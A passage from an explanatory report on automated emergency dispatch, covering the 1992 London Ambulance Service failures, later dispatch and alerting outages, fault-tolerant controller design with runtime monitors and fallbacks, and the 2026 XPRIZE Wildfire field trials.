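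Allocators could work around these problems because they sat with the radio operators, updated the records by hand and overrode bad proposals. Managers ended this arrangement on 26 October, when they rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, merged the three divisions into one operation and stopped using the paper records. They also decided to use only the computer's proposed allocations, which the South West Thames inquiry called "a high risk move". The software itself had not changed in any relevant way in the preceding weeks.

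The service knew of 81 unresolved faults that morning. It had classified 44 as faults that would worsen service to patients, and two as severe enough that the system should not go into operation until they were fixed. A person still accepted each allocation, but no longer had most of the information needed to recognise a bad one.

### How the errors fed on each other

The system coped at first because there were few calls. As the morning got busier, the errors began to reinforce each other:

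1. Positions and statuses reached the software late or wrong, and staff could no longer correct them quickly.
2. The software sent several ambulances to the same incident, or sent a distant one when a nearer one was free. It also listed fewer and fewer ambulances as available. Searching for more distant ones took more computing, which slowed it down.
3. When a report did not fit the expected sequence, the software issued an exception message for staff to deal with. Unanswered messages generated more messages. Incidents that already had an ambulance returned to the waiting list, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen.
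4. Patients waited longer, so people rang again to ask where the ambulance was. There were too few call takers, and the average time that a call rang before anyone answered peaked at about 10 minutes.
5. Crews became frustrated with wrong allocations and angry members of the public. This may have made them more likely to press the buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which gave the software more wrong data.

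Such a loop can continue after the rush has passed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose staff can clear 50 exception messages an hour, ordinary work produces 40, and every two messages left over at the end of an hour produce one more in the next. A single busy hour with 60 new messages leaves a backlog of 10, which staff clear within two hours. Two such hours in a row leave a backlog of 25. Even if ordinary work then falls back to 40 messages an hour, the backlog produces another 12.5 in the next hour, making 52.5 new messages when staff can clear only 50. The backlog will keep growing until someone adds staff or changes the way of working.

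Some attempts to relieve the pressure had side effects. At one point staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Managers also told staff to minimize voice contact with crews. As a result, more of the computer's orders reached the ambulances, but there was less chance to correct the wrong ones.

The inquiry found no evidence that the two days were exceptionally busy, although the service's managers had suggested that unusually high demand contributed to the problems. On each day, the service carried fewer emergency patients than on an average October day. Adjusted for the extra repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6% above average. According to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley withdrew her earlier explanation that there had been too many calls. She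 told MPs that the system "requires perfect use throughout".

The inquiry reached a similar conclusion. The computer did not fail in a technical sense on 26 and 27 October, and overall it did what its designers had intended. But the design needed almost perfect information about every vehicle, and the designers had not considered what would happen without it.

### The crash on 4 November

After the October failure, staff went back to taking calls on the computer and choosing ambulances themselves. This worked reasonably well for a week. Then, shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed down and froze.

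This time the cause was a minor programming error. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used a little of the server's memory every time an ambulance was sent out and never released it, so the server eventually ran out. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up the changeover only for the paperless version of the system. The service was using printers as a stopgap, and nobody had tested a server failure in that setup.

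Staff checked the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then switched to paper. Few calls came in at that hour, so the disruption was small. The crash was also easy to recognise, whereas in October the computer had kept producing allocations, so staff had no obvious moment to take over.

### What is known about deaths

News reports in 1992 suggested that the October failure might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union said it had killed patients. Digital Health's later article about another failure, *London Ambulance IT down for five hours on NYD*, described the 1992 system as "linked to 30 deaths".

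Coroners had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991, and the South West Thames inquiry reported that no coroner had found the service to blame for a death. This does not prove that nobody died because of a delay, since most of that period came before the October failure and it can be very hard to establish whether faster help would have saved a patient. In the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, one MP named three constituents who had died after what he considered unacceptable waits, but he did not say whether they were waiting during the October failure.

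Coroners do sometimes blame such systems. Patient Safety Learning's *151 systemic failings with 999 call handling service criticised* describes a 90-year-old woman in south-east England who died in 2017 after waiting almost two hours for an ambulance. The coroner found that neglect had contributed to her death, criticised "systemic" failings in a computer call-handling system, and said a human would have prioritised the calls differently.

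### Distrust, training and a slower plan

London's ambulance managers repeatedly accused crews of deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence for this and thought misuse could have been only one of many causes of the failure. Crews had practical reasons to dislike the system, which often sent them far from their home stations and no longer let stations choose which vehicle to send. Control room staff heard the crews' complaints and had to restart frozen screens. By October, many people expected the system to fail.

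Training did not help much. Most of it took place well before the original January deadline, so by October staff had forgotten some of it and the software had changed. Crews and control room staff trained separately, so neither group fully understood how its actions affected the other, even though one missed button press by a crew could make an ambulance unavailable to an allocator.

The inquiry still supported computer dispatch, but recommended introducing it in steps over as long as four years:

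- The computer would first handle calls and addresses, and print each incident for a human allocator.
- Once vehicle positions and statuses were reliable, allocators would see them on screen but continue to choose.
- The software would then suggest ambulances to the allocators. Call takers could send an ambulance themselves only after everyone had full confidence in the suggestions, and only if it was close, for example within 10 minutes.

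The inquiry team wanted automation to help people manage ambulances, and not to replace them until the software was more capable and its data almost completely accurate.

### London's later systems

Later systems also had serious failures. According to Digital Health, one crashed nine times in two weeks in 2006 after an upgrade. Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) reports that in 2009 staff spent almost two hours writing calls on paper and directing crews by radio.

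In June 2011 the service tried to switch to a new system, CommandPoint, but had to go back to the old one. Digital Health's *LAS plans for IT go-live and failure* (2012) reports that some responses were more than three hours late. One patient died, but investigators couldn't determine whether a faster response would have helped. They found that testing had missed critical configuration problems and that there were no procedures for a critical failure. Almost two decades earlier, the 1992 inquiry had asked for thorough testing and a reliable backup. The service then planned progressively longer live runs. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that it adopted CommandPoint in March 2012, after three successful live tests.

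CommandPoint's worst known failure came just after midnight on New Year's Day 2017, the busiest night of the year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traced it to an upgrade 18 months earlier that had stopped the database from properly emptying its "recycle bin". Managing the bin eventually took up all the available computing resources. As in November 1992, the effects of a small fault had built up unnoticed until the system became unusable.

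Staff trained regularly on the paper backup, but it was too slow for that night. The service normally gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., and on New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 2,500. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy too and could give only limited help, so other emergency services answered 494 of London's calls. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but staff then had to copy the paper records into it while new calls kept coming in, and full recovery took another four hours.

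One man waited 48 minutes for an ambulance and died. BBC News' *Victor Bede* reports that the ambulance service accepted he should have had help sooner, but the coroner said it was impossible to know whether earlier treatment would have saved him.

Four months later, London Ambulance Service used the same paper backup during planned maintenance. An upgrade failed and staff stayed on paper until 1.30 p.m., but the service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. The maintenance had begun overnight, when there were few calls. A disaster would probably be more like New Year's Day, with many extra calls and neighbouring services that are also overstretched.

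The service moved to its current system, Cleric, in September 2022. Soon afterwards it stopped publishing response times because some looked wrong, according to London Ambulance Service's *Integrated Performance Report*. HSJ's *Review launched into ‘inaccurate’ ambulance data* reported that the service might have been underreporting its response times for several years.

London has kept people in charge of dispatch. In *Data for Ambulance Dispatch*, Drake, Pollitt and colleagues (2018) describe dispatch as a series of decisions staff make with computer support. In *New high tech control room to receive and answer London’s 999 calls*, published before Cleric's launch, the London Ambulance Service also described the software as a tool for staff to assess and prioritise calls and dispatch ambulances.

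### What carries over to systems that learn

Many of the causes in 1992 were specific to the project. Managers allowed less than a year from the finished specification to full operation, although consultants had advised 19 months even for a ready-made system. They chose a bid about £700,000 cheaper than the next one, and the small company that led the work had never built a dispatch system. Relations between managers and staff were already poor after a long pay dispute. Dalcher's *Disaster in London* emphasises the service's culture and finances, and *The London Ambulance Computer-Aided Despatch System*, from the University of St Andrews, uses the case to teach human and organisational factors. A better-run project could have avoided much of this, and better positioning equipment would also have helped.

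A learned policy or a tree search needs accurate data on where the ambulances are and which are free just as much as London's system did. The Nashville researchers did not test their learned policy with wrong ambulance positions or statuses. The errors they did test were random, whereas in London each bad allocation made further errors more likely. A realistic test would let the controller's mistakes affect the data it receives next. The inquiry made a similar but simpler point, that testers could have included lost signals and wrong positions in an automated test.

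A policy trained on such failures might learn to distrust a position that had not changed for ten minutes. But training records can be misleading. Data from the months before 26 October would have included all the corrections that allocators made by hand, so a policy trained on that data could have looked reliable until those corrections stopped. A policy could also learn to prefer the wrong ambulances from incorrect response times, like those London may have recorded before 2022.

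Errors in a learned policy may also be harder to repair. Programmers could find and correct the formula that missed every 53rd vehicle, but a neural network with a similar error has no single formula to correct. In 1992 the supplier also changed the software informally to please users, so the version in use sometimes differed from the one testers had checked. A controller that keeps learning in service creates the same problem unless someone freezes each version and tests it before use.

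## How is a controller kept working when sensors, links and software fail?

Some failures are obvious, such as a server crash, which everyone in the control room sees. Others look like normal operation. If a boat's tracker freezes, the map shows the boat as stationary, just as it would if the crew had stopped to help someone out of a window.

| Failure | Example in a flood | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
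| Stale or missing data | A river gauge jams | The value stops changing, or its time stamp gets old |
| Lost links | Water reaches a phone mast's power supply | Many boats go silent together |
| Lost vehicles | A boat hits a submerged fence | One boat goes silent or stays in one place too long |
| Software faults | An update crashes the dispatch server | A frozen screen, or nothing until a wrong order goes out |
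| Overload | Ten times the usual number of calls | Queues grow slowly at first, then very fast |
| Inputs unlike the training data | A travel-time model has to judge streets under a metre of water | Often nothing, because the model still returns a plausible number |
| False data or cyberattack | Someone sends fake calls or forged positions | Reports contradict other sources, or staff can't log in |

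When a boat stops reporting, the controller can't determine at first whether the boat is lost or only the link, but the number of silent boats helps narrow down the cause. If each of six boats independently loses contact 5% of the time, the chance that all six are silent at once is about one in 64 million, so a shared cause such as a failed radio mast is almost certain. If only one is silent, someone should call it on another radio channel or ask the nearest crew to look for it.

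Missing data are especially harmful when software fills the gap with a default. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, but the warning went to nearly 10 million residents. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) explains that the outline of the evacuation area never reached the federal alert channel. Genasys, the software supplier, blamed a network disruption. Without the outline, the alert defaulted to the whole county, and the software didn't tell staff that the outline was missing.

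The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that Genasys could not reproduce the error but had added a warning that appears when a sender is about to issue a county-wide alert. The warning is useful whatever caused the error, because a missing outline is much more likely to be a mistake than a decision to warn ten million people.

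### Why backups fail together

Suppose the command post can reach its boats through the mobile network or a radio relay on a hill, and each link is down 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both links are down at the same time 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or about 11 minutes in a 72-hour flood.

Now suppose a fifth of each link's failures have a cause that disables both links, such as a power cut. Engineers call these common-cause failures. They disable both links 0.2 × 5% = 1% of the time. Each link also fails independently 4% of the time, and these failures overlap 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time. In total, both links are down about 1.16% of the time, or 50 minutes in the same flood.

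Adding a third link with the same weakness only lowers the share of time that all links are down together to about 1.01%. Giving the relay its own battery would be better. If that cut shared failures from a fifth of each link's failures to a tenth, two links would be down together only 0.7% of the time.

A disaster increases both how often links fail and the share of failures that have a common cause. If each of the two links is down 30% of the time during a flood, and four fifths of that downtime comes from shared causes, the boats have no link about 24% of the time. A planner who assumed the links fail independently would expect 9%, and one who used figures from ordinary years would expect almost none.

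Software can also be the shared cause. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update affected fewer than 1% of Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), but some of those belonged to emergency services. In Phoenix and Portland people could still call 911, but the dispatch computers were down and staff had to handle calls manually. In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls did not arrive at all, so police gave out other numbers. Firefighters in Columbus could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles.

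Early accounts of the outage's scale differ. Communications Daily's *Global IT Outage Affected 911 Systems, Broadcasters, Nielsen* (2024) reported that authorities in about half the states had heard from call centres with dispatch software problems. On the day of the outage, the National Sheriffs' Association's *Sheriffs Guidance on 911 Service Outages* (2024) said that fewer than five agencies had reported outages and that the nation's dispatch systems were unaffected. The association was probably counting only the agencies that had contacted it, and what happened in Phoenix and Portland contradicts its claim about dispatch systems.

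From just after 1 a.m., New Hampshire's 911 call takers could see incoming calls but could not answer them. The New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications' *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (2024) says a backup system was taking calls normally by 3.30 a.m. Until then, staff read the numbers off their screens and called 49 people back. Mark Doyle, the state's 911 director, told Communications Daily that something entirely outside your control can still go wrong when you think you have everything covered.

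Two servers in different towns are a poor backup for each other if both install the same update on the same night, because a faulty update could disable both. A backup from another supplier, with its own power and operating system, shares fewer causes of failure. But it costs more, and staff get less practice on each system.

After the false alert, Los Angeles County switched for three weeks to the state's alerting software, CodeRED. Ten months later, criminals attacked CodeRED. Muller (2025), in *CodeRED Decommissioned*, told residents of Beltrami County, Minnesota, that customers lost access on 10 November 2025. The federal alert system also cut off agencies that used CodeRED, which the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) described as a precaution. The attack therefore left Beltrami County unable to place warning calls or send federal mobile phone alerts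 directly. It could still ask the state to send those alerts, but this was slower. Fort Worth reported that it could still send federal alerts using its backup procedures.

A ransomware attack left dozens of agencies without the CodeRED emergency notification system for about two weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack*. Crisis24, which owned CodeRED, abandoned the damaged platform and moved customers to a new one. But managing director Grégoire Pinton wrote in *Announcement from CodeRED by Crisis24* that the newest usable copy of the data dated from 31 March. Anyone who had signed up in the seven months after that would have been missing from the restored list. In Colorado, Weld County's *Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents* (2025) announced the return of alerts only on 16 December.

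The FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that attackers have used AI since at least October to automate attacks on critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the term an executive order prescribes for AI (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

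### Age limits and health checks

A controller needs to know when a reading is too old to use. A simple age limit is the largest tolerable error divided by the fastest likely rate of change. If the river can rise 30 centimetres an hour and an error of 10 centimetres is acceptable, a gauge reading is usable for 20 minutes. A boat travelling at 20 kilometres an hour can be 500 metres away after 90 seconds, so its position expires much sooner. A list of which crew members are paramedics may stay valid for the whole shift.

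After the limit, the software should mark the value as unknown and stop treating it as current. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this for every component that feeds another. Each component would state the conditions it needs, such as image quality or a maximum delay, and report "unknown" or a degraded status when those conditions no longer hold. Otherwise a damage map might leave a cloud-covered road blank, and the routing program might treat the blank as a clear road and send an ambulance into water, even if the map had an excellent test score. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a model's benchmark results do not show that the whole system will fail safely.

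Engineers have each boat or server send a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals so that they find out quickly when one stops working. Suppose six boats each send a heartbeat every 30 seconds and 5% of messages are lost at random. If the software raises an alarm after two missed messages in a row, it will raise about 40 false alarms a day. Waiting for three missed messages reduces that to about two a day, and waiting for four reduces it to about one every ten days. Each extra message also delays the alarm for a real failure by 30 seconds.

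A heartbeat proves only that a device can send messages. The tracker on a stranded boat may keep transmitting for hours, so the software should also check for progress, for example by querying a boat that has not moved for 15 minutes when loading takes five. The software can also test the main controller by giving it a made-up incident every few minutes, in a separate copy of the data, and checking that the answer is sensible.

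Forged data need other checks. A digital signature shows that a position report came from the boat's own tracker, but not that the tracker's satellite signal was genuine. Comparing the reported position with the boat's speed and with what other crews can see makes forgery harder. The agency can also limit the damage from a false report, for instance by letting a single unconfirmed source redirect a drone but not a boat.

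### Handing control to a simpler program

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks what the main controller is about to do, and if the action could lead to an unsafe state, a simpler backup takes over. The main controller can be a neural network or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

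The version that switches between two complete controllers is called the Simplex architecture. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 follows the same idea by running a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the simpler control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within limits that the older design could handle.

The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. A rescue boat can have the same problem with fuel. If it burns 0.3 litres a minute, has 12 litres left and is ordered to collect a family 25 minutes away, it will arrive with 4.5 litres but need 7.5 to get back. A good monitor simulates the next step of the main controller's plan followed by the backup's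 "go home" rule, and steps in if the boat would run dry. A monitor that only checks whether the tank is empty would approve the order. This boat would have to turn round after 20 minutes at the latest, or sooner if it must keep a reserve.

Often the monitor needs to block only one order. Designers can write hard constraints that every order must satisfy, whichever program produced it: enough fuel to return, no crew beyond its maximum hours, and no district left without a boat unless the commander approves. If an order violates a constraint, the software looks for the closest acceptable alternative, such as the next-nearest boat with a full tank, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

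*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) applies a related limit to drones that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model interprets the request, but it can act only through a fixed set of conventional programs, and an operator previews and confirms each movement. This restricts the model to the kinds of command people designed, though it might still choose the wrong building.

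Engineers can retrain the main controller without verifying the monitor and backup again, which is a big practical advantage. The backup may not need verification in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the backup's plans while the system runs. Before accepting a command, the system checks that the command and the backup's plan for what follows are safe together. If they are, it stores that plan as its new fallback. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. The researchers prove that this keeps the system safe, and demonstrate it with groups of robots and F-16s whose controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands.

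The approach works well for a single drone, which can usually hover or land, but less well for allocating a whole fleet, because keeping every boat at the dock leaves people without rescue. A fallback such as "send the nearest boat with enough fuel" can guarantee that no crew gets an impossible order, but not that help arrives in time. Pettet and colleagues list run-time guarantees for complete emergency systems as an open problem.

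### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor also makes mistakes, and because good decisions greatly outnumber bad ones, most of its alarms can be false. For example, suppose the main controller makes 1,000 decisions and five are seriously wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the wrong decisions but also rejects 2% of the good ones will switch to the fallback about 24 times, and about 20 of those switches will be false alarms.

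If each switch adds 10 minutes to patients' total waiting time and each wrong decision that gets through adds 60, the monitor reduces the added waiting from 300 minutes to about 274. If it rejected 3% of good decisions, the added waiting would be about 374 minutes, and patients would be better off without the monitor. But if each wrong decision added 600 minutes, even a monitor that rejected 3% of good decisions would cut the added waiting from 3,000 minutes to about 640.

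Frequent switching also confuses crews, who may receive half of one plan and half of another. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which hand control back as soon as the situation is safe again, from latched ones, which wait until a set release condition is met. On a network that drops out every few minutes, an unlatched monitor could keep switching back and forth. A latched one avoids this but leaves the fleet on the simpler rule for longer.

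The monitor can miss a real problem if it relies on the same wrong data as the controller. If both use a map from before the flood, both will approve a route over a bridge that no longer exists. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model they are based on. The monitor's software can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee depends on the monitor and the backup running correctly. If a server crash stops the controller, the monitor and the backup together, no working program is left to take over.

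### Six boats lose their network

A planned reduced mode tells everyone in advance how to work with less. A town might agree on these:

| What still works | Who allocates boats | How |
|---|---|---|
| Data links to every boat | The controller proposes, a commander approves | It replans for the whole town |
| Voice radio only | A dispatcher | The nearest boat goes, using positions that crews read out |
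| Contact only at the landing points | An officer at each landing | Crews work down a list |
| No contact | Each crew | The crew clears its own street, then returns |

Suppose the town has six boats, three at a western landing and three at an eastern one, with the flooded centre between them. Twelve households are waiting in the west and six in the east. Each round trip takes 50 minutes and brings back one household. At 2 p.m., with all the boats at their landings, a power failure shuts down the mobile mast and the radio relay.

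The heartbeat signals from all six boats stop at the same time, so the software reports a network failure rather than six sinkings. It marks their positions as unknown and stops issuing orders. Each boat's tablet already holds a map and both lists of households as they stood at 2 p.m., and each crew starts at the top of the list for its own side.

If each side worked only through its own list, the eastern boats would finish at 3.40 p.m. and sit idle, while the western boats would need until 5.20. The town has therefore also agreed that a crew that finishes its list will cross to the other side, which takes 15 minutes, and work up from the bottom of that list. At 3.40 the western crews have collected six households and are setting out for the seventh, eighth and ninth. The eastern crews take the twelfth, eleventh and tenth. The last boat lands at 4.45 p.m., as early as possible under any central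 plan with these boats and distances, and no two crews go to the same house.

The rule works less well when conditions change. Suppose a neighbour reaches the eastern landing on foot at 2.30 and reports a family in sudden danger. With a working link, the controller could have diverted a boat at once, but now the officer has to wait until the first boat returns at 2.50. After a breakdown, the lists may also no longer match what crews have done, so crews mark each house they have emptied, which requires no electronics.

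Starting from opposite ends of a list removes most of the guessing about what other crews will do, but it doesn't work for problems that can't be written as a list. Crews could instead use the decentralised planning described earlier. In the Nashville simulations by Pettet and colleagues, this method also adapted when ambulances failed or incidents moved to other parts of the city.

The command post also has to decide when to stop waiting for a boat that has gone silent, and it can do this by giving each assignment an expiry time. If the boat was due back at 2.50 and has a 20-minute margin, the household it was sent to goes back on the waiting list at 3.10. Two boats may go to the same house if the margin is shorter, but a longer margin may keep a family waiting for a boat that has sunk.

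### Going back to normal

Old messages may arrive when a network recovers. In the days after the Los Angeles false alert, some phones kept receiving warnings although no alert was active. The county at first relayed an explanation that phone equipment was regaining power and sending stored messages. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia later ruled out downed towers in its report and attributed the warnings to network overload, long alert durations, and messages without unique identifiers.

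An order to a boat can also be out of date by the time it arrives. For example, "go to Mill Lane" may reach one crew two hours after another has evacuated the house there. Each order therefore needs a unique number and an expiry time, so that the boat's tablet can discard duplicates and expired orders.

The town would first wait until the link has been stable for, say, ten minutes. The boats then upload what they have done, and the software merges their logs with the command post's records. If one record shows a house as empty and another shows people waiting there, someone asks the crew. The controller runs in advice mode until its records match what crews report, then goes back to preparing orders. Recovery takes staff as well as time, as London's dispatchers found on New Year's Day 2017.

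### Beyond the planned modes

In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), David Woods, an American engineer who studies how people and machines cope with surprises, argues that planned responses never cover every situation and that every system performs well only within a limited range. Near the edge of that range, a brittle system collapses suddenly. Woods calls the ability to keep working beyond it graceful extensibility, and argues that this depends on noticing early that capacity is running out and getting help from neighbouring systems before it is gone.

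Early notice matters because one or two extra incidents an hour can overwhelm a dispatcher who is already busy. Suppose one dispatcher needs three minutes per incident on average, incidents arrive at random, and handling times also vary at random. At 16 incidents an hour, the dispatcher is busy 80% of the time and a new incident waits 12 minutes on average. The average wait rises to 27 minutes at 18 incidents an hour and 57 minutes at 19. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing.

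Real surges are far larger than that. When fires broke out on Maui on 8 August 2023, dispatchers handled more than 4,500 calls and texts, compared with about 400 on a typical day, according to The Hospitalist's *US 911 System Is Nearing Its Own Emergency*.

Woods's argument suggests that a controller should show the commander how much spare capacity remains as well as the recommended moves. If every boat is busy but nobody has waited long yet, response times still look fine, but the commander already needs to call neighbouring towns because their crews may take hours to arrive. The controller can also postpone less urgent work, such as moving people who are safe on an upper floor.

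This account fits London's growing backlog in 1992 well. But it is a general theory drawn largely from case studies, and a town can't use it to work out how many boats to hold in reserve. Holding a boat back helps with the next surprise but makes someone who needs help now wait longer.

### Testing for a flood that rarely comes

Disasters are too rare for engineers to establish a controller's reliability by counting successes. If a controller gets through 20 floods without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% per flood, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 floods in a row without a serious failure. A town with one serious flood every five years would need about 1,500 years, and both the town and the software would change long before then. The threshold in commercial aviation for the most serious failures is one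 per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure.

A simulator can run thousands of floods overnight, but the results apply only to the kinds of flood it generates. If the simulated mobile masts never fail, a controller's perfect record doesn't show whether it can cope when masts do fail.

Fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose, fills some of the gap. Testers freeze a boat's reported position, delay messages by ten minutes, send each message twice, remove a third of the fleet, or shut down the server in the middle of a plan. They should also combine faults, because disasters cause several together. With 20 kinds of fault there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testers should begin with groups that share a cause. A power cut that stops the mast, the gauge and the command post's server is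 a more useful test than three unrelated faults. Maui's figures suggest testing overload with at least 11 times the normal number of calls.

In silent running, the controller receives live data and records what it would have ordered, while human dispatchers make the real decisions. This produces thousands of comparisons within weeks, without risk to patients. Reviewers can examine the cases where the controller and dispatchers disagreed, but disagreement alone does not show which decision was right, and no one sees what would have happened if the controller's order had gone out. The dispatchers' corrections may also make the data look more reliable than they are, as in London before October 1992.

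Exercises test the people and the backup procedures as well as the software. Merritt and colleagues plan to study their drone system in realistic exercises because they expect to find failures that laboratory tests would miss. An exercise should include at least one unannounced switch to the fallback, because staff lose skills they never use. Michigan Public (2025), citing a review of the response to the January 2025 fires, reported that only four Los Angeles County employees had training on the county's new alert software when the fires hit. The county had signed the expanded contract the previous November.

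Releasing updates in stages limits the harm from faults that testing misses. An agency might put a new version in one district on quiet shifts, keep the old version ready, and expand only after a set period without trouble. It should never update the main system and its backup at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service, a CrowdStrike executive told Congress that the company adopted gradual rollouts and more testing after the July 2024 outage. With security updates, however, computers that wait for the new version remain open to attack. An agency may reasonably install an urgent patch on its main system within hours and keep the backup disconnected from the internet until the patch has proved reliable.

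## How well do autonomous systems perform in field trials and benchmarks?

In June 2026, three teams tested autonomous firefighting systems near Nenana, Alaska, in the finals of XPRIZE Wildfire. Software had to run almost the whole control loop without a pilot steering: find a fire, decide whether it was a real target, choose a drone and send it. All three systems found a fire, but none put one out in time.

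In the XPRIZE Wildfire finals, each system ran for eight hours and faced up to three small fires, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). Each had 10 minutes to find and extinguish a fire hidden within 1,000 square kilometres. Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, reports that volunteers also lit barbecues and campfires as decoys, which the drones had to leave alone. The volunteers stood by to put out any fires the drones missed. The University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* gives the area as 700 square kilometres for its researchers' team, so the area may have varied between teams.

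At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 6 kilometres in five minutes. If finding the fire takes the other five minutes, a team needs at least nine drone bases to reach every point in even the smaller area of 1,000 square kilometres, and it has no time left to put the fire out. Choosing where to base the drones is therefore the same kind of problem as choosing where to station ambulances.

### From 29 teams to three

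Mouallem reports that 29 teams qualified for the autonomous part of the competition and 15 reached the semifinals, where XPRIZE tested 13 systems in the field. XPRIZE picked five finalists in January 2026. Other accounts give much larger starting numbers, up to "nearly 300", probably because they count every team that signed up.

Two finalists, FireSwarm Solutions and Data Blanket, dropped out before the trip to Alaska. FireSwarm, a Canadian company, had raised money and wanted to focus on getting its system to customers. Only weeks before the finals, XPRIZE gave an open place to AURA Foresight, which combined two former semifinalists from Britain and Australia.

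A fourth team, Wildfire Quest, reached Alaska. The team, a partnership between Silicon Valley high school students and professional drone companies, had designed a capsule for dropping fire suppressant. The Federal Aviation Administration did not approve it, so the team improvised with vacuum-sealed bags released through a trapdoor. It withdrew hours before its test. XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why, so it is unclear whether the capsule was the reason.

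That left Anduril, Dryad Networks and AURA. Dryad was due to go first but postponed because crucial equipment had not arrived. These setbacks matter for real use, since a fire department also needs approval for whatever its drones drop and needs the equipment in place before a fire starts, but they don't show whether the software can find a fire.

### How the three systems worked

Anduril, an American defence company, used a tower with infrared sensors and a fleet of aircraft that scanned the forest. Its software, Lattice Fire, combined their detections. After confirming a fire, the software sent the closest suppression drone, again following the nearest-first rule. The drone checked the fire's position with its own infrared sensor on the way and was meant to drop balls of fire retardant.

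AURA mounted cameras on boom lifts to watch for smoke. One camera gives only the smoke's direction, so the software estimates its position by following a line in that direction across an elevation map until it meets the ground. A second camera's line refines the estimate. At 10 kilometres, an error of one degree moves the estimate by about 175 metres, so a small drone with thermal cameras and a laser range finder flies out first to locate the fire and rule out decoys. Larger drones then carry the suppressant. The team used equipment that anyone can buy.

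Dryad, a German company, used solar-powered sensors that detect the gases from a smouldering fire before flames appear. An alert launches one drone to find the fire, and a second follows with up to 100 litres of suppressant. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reports that Dryad placed 170 sensors.

Dryad's network is thin for such a large area. Spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, the sensors would be 2.4 kilometres apart, and a fire midway between four of them would be 1.7 kilometres from the nearest. In a wind of 3 metres per second, the gases would take more than nine minutes to drift that far. The sensors detected their fire within minutes, so it probably started fairly close to one. The company may have put the sensors where fires seemed most likely, but a fire elsewhere could take much longer to detect.

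Sending one drone to look and then another to act also takes time. If the fire is 6 kilometres away and each drone flies at 20 metres per second, the two flights use up the full 10 minutes. Launching both together would save five minutes, but then every decoy would also draw a suppression drone away from its base. During a real outbreak, that drone might be needed elsewhere.

### What happened in Alaska

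Anduril had its trial on 19 June and failed to detect either of its first two fires. Mouallem, who was there, describes the company as struggling to get consistent detections across its machines. With less than two hours left, the judges said it could withdraw, demonstrate only the suppression drones, or try once more, and it chose to try again. The third attempt must have gone better, because EcoPortal reports that all three teams passed the detection part of the test.

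According to EcoPortal, two teams then got their suppression systems to a fire and began attacking it, but neither extinguished it within the limit. Dryad was evidently one of the two. Two weeks after the finals, Dryad Networks (2026) announced that its drones had "located and attacked the fire without human involvement", but did not claim that they had put it out. Its chief executive, Carsten Brinkschulte, still said that extinguishing fires before they become catastrophic "is a reality".

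Dryad Networks had earlier reported a better result from a demonstration for the XPRIZE jury during the semifinals, where it said its system detected and extinguished a fire less than 12 minutes after ignition. That is impressive, but it suggests the company was close to the 10-minute limit even at an event it had organised around its own system.

| Team | Found a fire | Put one out in time | Award |
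|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Yes, after missing two | No | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for detection |
| Dryad | Yes | No | $800,000 |
| AURA | Yes | No | $500,000 |

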